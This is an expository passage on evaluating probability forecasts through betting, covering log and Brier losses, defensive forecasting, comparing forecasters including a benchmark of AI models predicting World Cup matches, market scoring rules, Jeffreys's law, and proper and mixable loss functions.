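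The forecasts changed from day to day, so their Skeptic corrects each forecast p instead of using a fixed q. He takes the logarithm of the odds that p implies, multiplies it by β, and adds a constant, plus a further amount if it rained the day before. With β = 1 and nothing added, he accepts the forecast as it stands. A β below 1 moves it toward 50%, and a β above 1 moves it away. He doesn't know the right values, so he spreads his money over a range of them.

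The table gives their counts. The last column shows the forecasts after a correction with β = 1.5 and nothing added.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62 | 1 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 334 | 10 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 217 | 24 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 153 | 36 | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| 40% | 46 | 20 | 43.5% | 35.2% |
| 50% | 123 | 67 | 54.5% | 50.0% |
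| 60% | 52 | 38 | 73.1% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 42 | 36 | 85.7% | 78.1% |
| 80% | 40 | 36 | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| 90% | 23 | 22 | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| 100% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 99.9% |

(Kumon and colleagues print 43 days for the 70% row, but only 42 fits both their percentage and the 1,095 days in the period.)

The agency avoided clear-cut forecasts. It rained on 11% of the days when the agency forecast a 20% chance, and on 90% of the days when it forecast 80%. In hindsight, the best-fitting β was close to 1.5. Skeptic's capital grew strongly over the three years, though not in the rainy season of June and July.

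By the identity, the counts in the table determine what the correction with β = 1.5 would have earned on its own. Its log capital is about 22.6, so a starting capital of 1 would have grown to more than six billion. About 18.3 of the 22.6 comes from the days with forecasts of 10% and 20%. Nobody knew in 2009 that 1.5 was the right value, but if Skeptic had spread his money evenly over β from 0 to 2, he would have ended with roughly a ninth as much, or hundreds of millions.

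The strategy does not work for forecasts of 0% and 100%, so Kumon and colleagues treated these as 1% and 99%. This favoured the agency, because it rained once after a 0% forecast, and betting on rain at a price of zero would have made Skeptic infinitely rich. Their definition of a rainy day is a more serious concern, because a shower at noon did not count, while light rain at 9:00 may have counted even if it fell short of the amount the agency was forecasting. Some of the gap may therefore come from the definition.

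### Mistakes in betting and reporting

Kumon and colleagues also made a small version of the most common mistake, which is to choose the bets after seeing the outcomes. They had let β range from 0 to 1 in their simulations, but widened the range to 2 after seeing that 1.5 fitted the agency's record best. This does little harm here, because choosing a range from 0 to 4 in advance would have reduced Skeptic's final capital by only another factor of about 2. In a short record, the same mistake can change the verdict. A Skeptic who sees eight rainy days in ten and then claims to have bet on 80% reports a final capital of 6.87 instead of 2.75, and one who picks a new q for each day after the fact can report 1,024. A sign of this mistake is a rival probability that matches the observed frequency but has no dated record.

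People make the same mistake when they read a p-value as a bet. The p-value is the chance, if the forecasts are right, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on eight, the p-value is 5.5%, which corresponds to odds of 18 to 1. Skeptic could have won at those odds only by betting everything on eight or more rainy days, and he would have had to know the result to pick that threshold. Shafer suggests converting a p-value into 1/√(p-value) − 1, which here gives 3.3. He likes this formula because it is easy to remember, and says the choice among the many valid conversions is arbitrary.

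Information that arrives late has a similar effect. If Skeptic bets at noon against a forecast made at six in the morning, his winnings may show only that he had newer information about the weather. Bortolato gives the example of a simulated trial of insulin doses that checks participants against a computer model of their glucose levels. The test raised a false alarm in 95% of trials when the model ignored each participant's history, and in 2% when the model started from each participant's current state.

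Overbetting is harder to notice because the direction of the bets may be right. Skeptic's capital swings widely and shrinks over time, as it does with q = 0.70 in the table of growth rates. One way to detect overbetting is to recalculate the record with half-size bets, moving each q halfway back toward p. If the half-size bets would have made money while the full bets lost it, Skeptic was probably right about the direction and wrong about the size. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount because he knew his own probabilities contained errors.

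Skeptic may look at his capital every day and stop whenever he likes. By Ville's inequality, a rule such as "stop at 20" gives him no unfair advantage. The usual significance tests don't allow this. If someone tests a fair coin at the 5% level after every toss and stops at the first rejection, he will eventually reject the hypothesis that it is fair. Skeptic can also resume betting after a pause, or a second team can take over his capital and make new bets, so the results of successive studies multiply.

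The bettor may not keep betting and then report his highest capital as if he still had it. In the four-day example he had 3.86 after the third day, but he bet again and lost, so his result is 1.54. It would be 3.86 only if he had stopped after the third day. When someone makes this mistake, the reported capital doesn't match the final difference in log losses.

To keep some of the peak, he can divide his money in advance among accounts that make the same bets but stop at different levels, with a share of 1/√u in accounts that stop above level u. Half the money is then in accounts that stop at 4 or below. If the original strategy ever reaches a peak of m, the accounts that have stopped hold √m − 1 between them, whatever happens later. A peak of 20 leaves him at least 3.47, and a peak of 1,000 leaves at least 30.6. *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability* (2010), a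 working paper by Philip Dawid and colleagues, extends this kind of insurance to a Skeptic who follows no fixed strategy.

### Passing a test without skill

If Skeptic's capital stays near 1 for years, Forecaster may be good, or Skeptic may have been betting on the wrong fault, so it is natural to try a different bet. Kumon and colleagues simulated a case in which the chance of rain was always 50% while the forecasts alternated between 40% and 60%. A Skeptic who suspected that the forecasts were too low gained nothing. One who also allowed for β below 1 did well, because he could bet that the changes in the forecasts meant nothing.

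There is also a deeper reason not to treat a pass as proof of skill. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, show that a forecaster who knows Skeptic's rule can pass his test without knowing anything about the weather. The method works as follows:

1. Before the forecast, Skeptic announces how many tickets S(p) he will buy at each possible price p. The number must be a continuous function of p, so that a tiny change in the price never causes a jump in the bet.
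2. If S(p) is zero for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Skeptic makes no bet and his capital stays the same.
3. If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for tickets that can never return more than 1.
4. If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic then gives away tickets for nothing and pays out if it rains.

These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is positive at one price and negative at another must be zero somewhere between them. Skeptic's capital therefore never rises, even if Reality sees the forecast before choosing the weather and tries to discredit Forecaster.

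Forecaster can say 60% if Skeptic always bets as though the probability were 60%. He can say 50% every day if Skeptic only moves forecasts further from 50%, as in the correction with β = 1.5. Skeptic then never finds anything to bet on, but nobody learns anything from the forecasts.

Skeptic can test the law of large numbers by buying when past errors add up to a positive number and selling when they add up to a negative one. Forecaster can respond by saying 50% on the first day and afterwards giving a probability of 0 or 1 to match the previous day's weather. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, notes that the sum of the errors then never exceeds 1/2 in size. Someone who correctly gave 50% for each of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would typically have a sum about 50 in size. The forecaster who copies yesterday's weather does better on this test than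 one who knows the true probabilities, but his log loss becomes infinite the first time the weather changes.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the method as correcting past mistakes, since Forecaster needs only his own record and Skeptic's rule. To find the right p, he checks the two ends of the range and, if neither works, repeatedly halves the interval until he is close enough to a zero. The guarantee doesn't depend on the future resembling the past.

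More demanding tests produce more sensible forecasts. Vovk and colleagues consider a Skeptic who checks calibration by adding up past errors, with the most weight on days when the forecast was close to p. Forecaster then looks for a p around which his past errors cancel out. On 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, this method produced forecasts almost indistinguishable from those of a rule based on the running frequency. When 1,000 zeros followed, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. When 1,000 ones then followed, they rose again but paused around 50%.

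Skeptic's bets have to be continuous for this to work. Dawid gave an example in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. A Skeptic who buys below 50% and sells from 50% up can at least double his money every day. Defensive forecasts settle near 50%, and a continuous bettor cannot exploit them because he can't react sharply to the difference between 49.99% and 50%. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) removes the restriction by letting Forecaster draw his forecast at random and keep it hidden until the outcome is known. Forecaster can then almost surely prevent Skeptic from becoming infinitely rich with any given set of tests. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this version from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in Skeptic's bets.

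Skeptic can broaden his test by averaging strategies against all the faults he cares about, but each strategy then starts with a smaller share of the money and takes longer to show a result. Vovk and Shafer therefore warn against overstating the value of averaging.

A pass therefore shows that the forecasts fitted the outcomes in the respects that Skeptic bet on. It is better evidence of skill when Forecaster could not have known the bets in advance, or when Skeptic had useful information that Forecaster could have ignored. If Skeptic bets only on calibration, a forecaster can pass without looking at a weather map.

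Even accurate forecasts can mislead when they affect what happens. In an example of Vovk's, a person chooses between 0 and 1, and the outcome always matches his choice. He believes the outcome will always be 0, so he always chooses 0. His forecast is right every time, but he loses 1 each round, whereas he would have lost nothing by choosing 1.

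## Comparing two or more forecasters

A rival forecaster can play the role of Skeptic. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same events, and Ann bets at Ben's odds using her own probabilities. The logarithm of her final capital is Ben's total log loss minus hers, as it was for Skeptic. If Ben bets at Ann's odds instead, he ends with 1 divided by that capital.

Any one of several forecasters can set the odds at which the others bet. Suppose that over 100 days Ann's log losses total 58.0, Ben's 60.0 and Cara's 61.5. If Ann and Ben each start with 1 and bet at Cara's odds, Ann ends with 33.1 and Ben with 4.5. Ann has 7.4 times as much as Ben, and 7.4 is also what she would have ended with at Ben's odds. Choosing a different bookmaker changes the amounts but not their ratios. The London School of Economics promotes this kind of comparison as Weather Roulette, a game in which the player reinvests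 everything after each round. The school says that energy traders and weather centre managers grasp the game easily.

If Ann's capital reaches 20 when she bets at Ben's odds, that is evidence against Ben's probabilities, but Ann may still be the worse forecaster. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, Ben always says 50% and Ann always says 70%. As in the earlier table of growth rates, Ann's capital slowly shrinks in the long run, so Ben has the lower log loss. But her capital swings so widely that it has about a 90% chance of reaching 20 at some point. To find out who scores better on average, we need a different test. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) constructs confidence intervals for the average difference between two forecasters' scores. The intervals remain valid however often we look at them and whenever we stop, and they need no assumptions about how the forecasts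 or outcomes arose. The main theorems cover bounded scores such as the Brier loss, and the paper provides other methods for unbounded scores. It also applies the intervals to real baseball and weather forecasters.

### When the comparison misleads

Betting at each other's odds is a fair comparison when both forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. If they answer different questions, one may simply have had easier ones. In a dry place where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% has an average Brier loss of 0.09. In a place where it rains on half the days, one who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25. Dividing each forecaster's loss by these baselines doesn't make the losses comparable, because an error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average loss in either place, which becomes 0.11 in the dry place and 0.04 in the other after the division. MacKay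 (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores across tournaments with different events.

If the two lists of questions overlap, Ann can bet on the shared questions and leave her capital unchanged on the rest. This works well if neither forecaster chose the questions. If Ben answered only the questions he knew something about, the result shows only how well he forecasts those.

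Timing matters because a bettor with newer information can win without being more skilful. It also matters when forecasters revise their forecasts, and comparing revised forecasts requires a separate method.

A single extreme question can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose Ann gives an event 0.1%, Ben gives it 5%, and it happens. Ben's capital at Ann's odds is multiplied by 50. If Ann correctly says 60% on ordinary days when Ben says 55%, she needs about 770 such days to cancel that gain. Under the Brier loss she would need only 38. The factor of 50 correctly measures the evidence if the event really happened, but the verdict then depends on one question, and perhaps on how someone judged its outcome. It helps to calculate the capital without that question as well.

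### Luck and skill in tournaments

MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for the football World Cup and European Championship. To see how much luck matters, he imagines a contestant who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival whose forecasts are off by ten percentage points.

If the true chance is always 50% and the rival always says 60%, the rival's Brier loss is 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, or 0.26 on average. The perfect contestant's loss is always 0.25. The average gap is 0.01, but on any one question luck moves the rival's loss by 0.1. Over 100 questions, luck typically moves the rival's average loss by 0.01, as much as the gap, so the rival wins about 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, the rival wins about 2% of the time. Betting gives almost the same answer, since after 100 questions the perfect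 contestant's log capital at the rival's odds averages 2.0, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also works out a rule for comparing two ordinary forecasters. If their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 in average Brier loss over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won the first tournament, in 2010, by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a runner-up who had been submitting probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that his win was probably luck, and that the leading players could be ranked only to within three to five places.

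A prize for the winner alone also gives people a reason to misreport. Players just behind the leader do best by exaggerating, and MacKay, who was ahead, made his last forecasts more cautious to protect his lead. The department later changed to log scores, and some players who put all their probability on one outcome towards the end finished with an infinite loss.

In a larger test, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four AI models to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could stake up to $100 of play money. The researchers turned bookmakers' odds into probabilities by removing the margin. In the table, the Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between forecast and result for all three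 outcomes. The capital column shows what each model would have earned by betting its probabilities at the market's odds without the margin. I calculated it from the rounded log losses, so it could be off by about a tenth.

| Forecaster | Average Brier loss | Average log loss | Capital at the market's odds | Return on its own bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 1.1 | −18% |
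| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.5 | +8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.3 | +4% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 1.5 | +10% |
| Market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | 1 | none |

No model beat the market under the Brier loss. Claude and Grok beat it under log loss, but their capitals of 1.1 and 1.5 are too small to be evidence of skill. The real odds included a margin of about 5%, which would have turned these gains into losses. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-listed team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's.

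The returns on the models' own bets rank the models differently because they depend on the stakes. Claude had the second-lowest log loss of the five but the worst return. It bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made, but favourites did unusually well in this tournament. Ding and colleagues warn that differences between models over one tournament are very uncertain. Most of the odds were one bookmaker's opening prices, so the models may have seen news that came out after those odds were set.

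### Forecasts that change before the outcome

An election forecaster may publish a new probability every day for months, and a sports model may update after every point. Averaging the losses within each series treats the forecasts as separate pieces of evidence, although they all concern one outcome.

Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, has the forecasters bet against each other at every update. In his example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins, and both have an average Brier loss of 0.145.

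Alice and Bob each start with $50 and trade at the price at which their Kelly stakes match. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that, before they hold any bets, this price is the average of their forecasts weighted by capital. Bob's forecast for the home team is 80% and Alice's is 50%, so Bob backs the home team at 65%. When he lowers his forecast to 50%, the price also falls to 50% and his position is worth only $45. In the third quarter Alice raises her forecast to 80% and buys from Bob at 66%. She gains again when he raises his forecast to 80% too. Alice finishes with $59.45 and Bob with $40.55. They would have the same amounts if the home team had lost, because their bets cancel out once they agree.

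Beuoy then simulated 10,000 games in which the first side to reach 100 points wins, provided it leads by at least two. In each case he compared a correct model with a faulty one, and counted how often each method favoured the correct model.

| Fault in the other model | Betting | Average log loss | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one side 53% of points when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
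| Gives one side 50% of points when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Follows a meaningless variable | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Betting was best at catching models that changed their forecasts for no good reason, since such a model keeps buying at one price and selling at a worse one. He tried 110 combinations of true and false values for models whose only error was the chance of winning a point. After one game, betting was more accurate than comparing average losses in 50 combinations and less accurate in 46. When winnings carried over between games, betting was more accurate in 98 combinations after five games and less accurate in only 2 after 50 games.

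Betting's advantage over log loss here comes from the repeated forecasts. If each forecaster makes a single forecast per event, the two methods rank them identically. One of the two models was also always correct, which is rarely true outside a simulation. The result therefore doesn't show that betting is better in general.

Skeptic can test a single forecaster's revisions in the same way. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, lets him resell tickets at the next day's prices. Suppose that on Monday Forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on Wednesday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 40%. A Skeptic who sold a ticket for 0.70 on Monday can buy it back for 0.40 on Tuesday and keep 0.30, whether or not it rains. One such change proves nothing, because Forecaster may have received new data, and Vovk proves that any sequence of revisions could be consistent with some set of beliefs. But if Forecaster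 regularly overreacts, Skeptic can profit repeatedly.

Forecasts that look further ahead take longer to test because they overlap. Vovk considers a person who makes a decision every day for N days, with a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the next K days. If she always takes the decision with the lowest expected loss according to the forecasts, her total loss exceeds that of any other decisions by less than

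2√(KN ln(1/ε)),

unless Skeptic can multiply his capital by 1/ε. Over 1,000 days with ε = 1/20, this is about 109 for forecasts one day ahead and 290 for forecasts seven days ahead. To get the same guarantee per day, a record of seven-day forecasts has to be seven times as long. Vovk shows that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

In the extreme case, every decision concerns the last day. Suppose the forecast for that day is always a 40% chance of rain, and this is correct. Someone who follows the forecast predicts a dry day every time, but there is a 40% chance that he will be wrong every time and that someone who always predicts rain will be right every time. Because all the predictions depend on the same day's weather, a thousand of them are no better as evidence than one.

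### Market scoring rules

In a *market scoring rule*, forecasters challenge one another in turn, and anyone can join at any time. The economist Robin Hanson invented it to combine the advantages of scoring rules and betting markets. It works as follows:

1. A sponsor announces an initial forecast and agrees to pay its loss.
2. Each trader announces a new forecast and agrees to pay its loss. In return, the trader receives the loss of the forecast before it.
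3. When the outcome is known, the sponsor receives the loss of the last forecast.

For example, suppose the sponsor says 50%, one trader changes this to 70% and another to 60%. Under log loss they gain or lose these amounts:

| Participant | Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.50 | −0.182 | 0.223 |
| First trader | 0.70 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| Second trader | 0.60 | −0.154 | 0.288 |

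A trader who raises the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ gains b ln(p′/p), where b is a constant the sponsor chooses. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) notes that the sponsor has to cover only the final trader's score, since each trader covers the one before. A sponsor who starts at 50% therefore loses at most 0.693b, however many people trade. According to Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than a single trader.

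In practice people usually trade shares. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes such a market, in which each trader starts with £1,000. The odds on Yes are e^(η(Y − N)), where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares sold and η is the constant 1/b. With η = 1, moving the price from 50% to 70% takes 0.847 Yes shares. The price rises as the trader buys, and the shares cost 0.511 in total. The trader gains 0.336 if it rains and loses 0.511 if it doesn't, the same as the first trader in the table. A trader who cares only about the expected profit on the current trade will move the price to his own probability, but one who expects to trade again may do better by holding some information back.

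Vovk's *Laws of probabilities in efficient markets* shows how Hanson's market under log loss corresponds to an ordinary one. If Skeptic can reach a capital of K in the ordinary market, he can reach ln K in Hanson's by announcing the same probabilities, and vice versa. In the four-day example, Skeptic's capital of 1.543 in the ordinary market corresponds to a gain of 0.434 in Hanson's. A starting capital of 1 corresponds to 0, and losing everything corresponds to an infinite debt, so the ordinary market's ban on debt doesn't limit debt in Hanson's.

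The law of large numbers has an even simpler proof in Hanson's market under the Brier loss. Skeptic always announces a forecast that is higher than Forecaster's by a small ε. If Forecaster's error is y − p, Skeptic's daily gain is 2ε(y − p) − ε². After n days he has

εn × (2 × average error − ε),

which grows without limit if the average error keeps returning to ε or more. (If the forecast would exceed 1, he announces 1.) To keep his debts small, he can mix this strategy with one that copies Forecaster and never gains or loses anything.

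### Jeffreys's law

If two forecasters keep disagreeing, Skeptic can grow rich against at least one of them, even if he does not know which is wrong. Philip Dawid called this Jeffreys's law, after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys.

Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 60% and Ben gives it 40%. Skeptic opens an account against each of them with a capital of 1, and in both he bets as if the probability were 50%. Rain multiplies the account against Ann by 0.833 and the account against Ben by 1.25. If the day is dry, the two factors swap. Either way, the product of the two accounts grows by a factor of 1.042.

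For other forecasts, Skeptic multiplies the two probabilities of rain and takes the square root, and does the same for a dry day. The sum of the two results, H, is 1 if the forecasts are equal and less than 1 otherwise. He divides each result by H to get probabilities that add up to 1, and bets according to them. Whether or not it rains, this multiplies the product of the accounts by 1/H². *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) proves a general version for any set of possible outcomes.

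For forecasts of rain, this implies an inequality without H:

ln(capital against Ann) + ln(capital against Ben) ≥ sum of (Ann's forecast − Ben's forecast)².

If neither account ever reaches 20, the sum on the right can never reach 2 ln 20, or about 6. Ann and Ben can then differ by ten points or more on at most 599 days, however long they keep forecasting, and their forecasts must converge.

The next table shows how long Skeptic may have to wait until one of the accounts reaches 20.

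| Ann's forecast | Ben's forecast | Days until one account must have reached 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6 |
| 70% | 30% | 35 |
| 60% | 40% | 147 |
| 55% | 45% | 597 |
| 51% | 49% | about 15,000 |

These are worst cases, in which it rains on half the days and Ann and Ben are equally wrong. If Ann's 60% is right, the account against Ben should reach 20 in about 49 days. But the law is of little use on a short record. After a month in which Ann says 60% and Ben says 40%, it guarantees only that one of the accounts has reached about 1.8, too little to discredit either forecaster.

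Agreement also doesn't show that the forecasts are right. If Ann copies Ben, H is always 1 and Skeptic never places a bet. The AI models in the World Cup study were close to this, since their forecasts stayed so near the market's and one another's. Vovk's 2007 paper contains a partial converse for the case where Ann is known to be reliable and neither forecaster rules out anything the other allows. Skeptic then cannot grow rich against Ben if the distances between his forecasts and Ann's have a finite sum, but Ben will be discredited if the sum is infinite.

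Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, extends the law to forecasters who each day give probabilities for the whole future, including every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. He measures their disagreement by the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event, however far ahead. Either this difference tends to zero, or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich against at least one of them.

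Skeptic's strategy is similar to the one before, but H now measures how close the two forecasts of the whole future are. Whenever H is below 1 − ε, he looks for a number of days m over which the forecasts' closeness is already below 1 − ε. He buys tickets on every possible sequence of weather over those m days, in proportion to the square root of the product of the two forecasters' probabilities for that sequence, and holds them until the m days end. This multiplies the product of his accounts by more than 1/(1 − ε)². To catch smaller disagreements, he divides his money among strategies with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

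Here even a long record guarantees nothing, because m has no upper limit. Ann and Ben might agree on everything about the next 10,000 days and disagree about what follows, and Skeptic could not profit from their disagreement until those days had passed. Vovk regards finding a version with explicit bounds as an open problem.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classical result of this kind in 1962. They showed that the forecasts of two probability measures converge, with probability one under the first measure, if every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. The theorem does not apply if each measure gives a probability of one in a million to some event that has probability zero under the other, even if they agree about everything else. Vovk's version needs no such condition and holds for every sequence of outcomes, but it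 does require that people eventually learn the outcomes. If they never do, and each forecaster keeps repeating the same forecast, Skeptic's capital stays at 1 and their forecasts never converge.

Other loss functions have their own versions of the law. In *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, Dawid and Vovk (2009) let Skeptic compete as a third forecaster. Under the Brier loss, he announces the midpoint of the two forecasts, and his loss is always lower than the average of theirs by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, his loss is 0.01 a day lower than their average. So if the two forecasters keep disagreeing by a fixed amount, his lead over at least one of them grows without limit.

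Under the absolute loss, which is the distance between forecast and outcome, the midpoint of two forecasts does no better than the average of their losses. Dawid and Vovk give the example of a fair coin, with one forecaster who always says 0 and another who always says 1. Any forecast by Skeptic has an expected loss of 1/2, the same as theirs. His lead over each of them drifts up and down at random, and he cannot ensure that either lead tends to infinity.

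## Checking a loss function: its increasing and decreasing halves

When two forecasters keep disagreeing, someone who announces the midpoint gains on at least one of them under the Brier loss, but not necessarily under the absolute loss. This difference comes from the shapes of the loss functions, so we can check for it before collecting any forecasts. The checks below mostly follow Vovk's note on log loss, which splits a loss function into its increasing and decreasing halves.

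### The two partial losses

Write λ₀(p) for the penalty that a forecast of p receives if the event fails, and λ₁(p) for its penalty if the event happens. These are the partial losses. For log loss they are −ln(1 − p) and −ln p, and for the Brier loss they are p² and (1 − p)². Vovk sets three conditions:

- λ₀ is zero at p = 0 and increases with p.
- λ₁ is zero at p = 1 and decreases with p.
- Both are finite, except perhaps when the forecast is exactly 0 or 1.

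The zeros are only a convention. If the loss for a forecast of 0% on a dry day were 0.3, we could subtract 0.3 from λ₀ at every p. Each forecaster's total would fall by 0.3 per dry day, and the differences between their totals would stay the same. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) calls a loss function with these zeros "fair".

The directions of the two penalties matter more, because if both were lower at 60% than at 50%, nobody would ever have a reason to say 50%. The third condition means that a forecaster who gives both outcomes some probability can't suffer an infinite loss on a single day. Log loss needs the exception for forecasts of 0 and 1 because it can be infinite there, while the Brier loss is always finite.

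### The curve

We can draw a loss function by plotting each forecast as a point, with its dry-day penalty on the horizontal axis and its rainy-day penalty on the vertical axis. Points nearer the origin are better. As the forecast probability of rain, p, rises from 0 to 1, the point moves down and to the right, from the vertical axis (a forecast of 0% has no penalty on a dry day and the largest penalty on a rainy one) to the horizontal axis.

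The Brier loss curve runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0), bending toward the origin and passing through (0.25, 0.25) at p = 0.5. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues, 2010) gives its equation as √x + √y = 1. The log loss curve is e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ = 1. It passes through (0.693, 0.693), approaching the vertical axis as y grows and the horizontal axis as x grows. The absolute loss has penalties p and 1 − p, so its curve is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

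Vovk's third standard example, the spherical loss, is less popular. With r = √(p² + (1 − p)²), its penalty is 1 − (1 − p)/r if the event doesn't happen and 1 − p/r if it does. A 70% forecast of rain is penalised 0.606 on a dry day and 0.081 on a rainy one. As p varies, the two penalties trace a quarter circle of radius 1 centred on (1, 1).

The curve alone does not determine the loss function, because we also need to know which forecast belongs to each point. *The Geometry of Mixability* (Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson, 2023) gives the example of log loss with its halves swapped, so that a forecast of p has a loss of −ln p on a dry day and −ln(1 − p) on a rainy one. The curve is unchanged, but a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% does best by saying 30%.

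### Propriety

A loss function is proper if stating your true probability minimises your expected loss. If you believe p and announce q, your expected loss is

pλ₁(q) + (1 − p)λ₀(q),

and propriety means that no q gives a smaller value than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a larger one. The absolute loss fails this check. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

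For a smooth loss function, the expected loss must be level at q = p, so its slope there is zero:

pλ₁′(p) + (1 − p)λ₀′(p) = 0.

The ratio of the two slopes, λ₁′(p)/λ₀′(p), is therefore −(1 − p)/p. At 70% this is −3/7, which is the ratio under both the Brier loss, with slopes of −0.6 and 1.4, and log loss, with slopes of −1.43 and 3.33.

A bet has the same proportions. A ticket bought at 0.70 loses 0.70 on a dry day and gains 0.30 on a rainy one. Under a proper loss, raising your forecast slightly from p therefore has the same effect as buying some tickets at the price p. Let T(p) be the number of tickets per unit of increase in the forecast. Then λ₀′(p) = pT(p) and λ₁′(p) = −(1 − p)T(p). The Brier loss has T = 2 everywhere, and log loss has T = 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. In Hanson's market, moving the price from 50% to 70% took 0.847 tickets under log loss and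 would take 0.4 under the Brier loss.

The slope condition is also sufficient. If you believe p and are currently announcing q, raising q further means buying tickets at price q that are worth p to you, and your expected loss changes at the rate (q − p)T(q). As long as T is positive, raising q lowers your expected loss until q reaches p and increases it afterwards. Reid and Williamson call T the weight function and trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others. They also show how to build a proper loss from any choice of T by integrating xT(x) from 0 to the forecast for the increasing half, and (1 − x)T(x) from the forecast to 1 for the decreasing half.

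This is useful to anyone who wants errors in one direction to cost more. Suppose a flood agency minds a missed flood more than a false alarm, so it takes the Brier loss and triples the penalty when a flood happens. A forecaster who believes 20% then minimises his expected loss by saying 43%, and the agency gets inflated forecasts. It could choose T(p) = 2(1 − p) instead, which puts more weight on low probabilities. The penalties work out as

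λ₀(p) = p² − (2/3)p³ and λ₁(p) = (2/3)(1 − p)³.

A forecast of 0% before a flood has a loss of 2/3, twice the loss of 1/3 for a forecast of 100% before a dry day. Forecasters still minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

### Relabelling a curve

If a loss function fails this check, we can often repair it by keeping its curve and relabeling its points. For each p, take a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p and slide it outward from the origin until it touches the curve. The point of contact has the smallest expected loss for someone who believes p, so we label it p. Equivalently, a point where the curve has slope s gets the label 1/(1 − s).

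For example, suppose a website squares every announced number g before applying the Brier loss. Its users should then announce 70% when they believe 49%. The curve is still the Brier curve, and relabelling each g as g² recovers the users' beliefs. In the same way, the flood agency could keep its tripled penalty and read an announcement of 43% as 20%.

The method works best on a curve that bows toward the origin everywhere and has no corners or straight stretches. At a corner, lines of many slopes touch the same point, so different probabilities get the same penalties. Where the curve bulges away from the origin, no line touches it, so no belief would lead anyone to choose those points.

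The absolute loss gives a straight line, so the sliding line meets it at one end or the other, unless the sliding line's slope is exactly −1. Every probability above 50% gets the point (1, 0), and every one below 50% gets (0, 1). The relabelled loss is proper, but it only counts how often the forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%, so 51% and 99% score the same.

### Mixability

The next check concerns groups of forecasts. Suppose Ann forecasts a 90% chance of rain, Ben forecasts 50%, and we give them equal weight. Under the Brier loss, Ann's penalty is 0.81 on a dry day and 0.01 on a rainy one, and Ben's is 0.25 either way. Their average penalty is 0.53 on a dry day and 0.13 on a rainy one. The midpoint forecast, 70%, again does better on both, with penalties of 0.49 and 0.09.

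Mixability sets a harder target by replacing the plain average with an exponential one:

−(1/η) ln(sum of weight × e^(−η × loss)).

This average leans toward the smaller losses, more so as η increases. *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality* (Reid, Williamson and colleagues, 2014) defines a loss as η-mixable if, for any forecasts and any weights, there is a single forecast whose loss is no more than this average, whatever the outcome.

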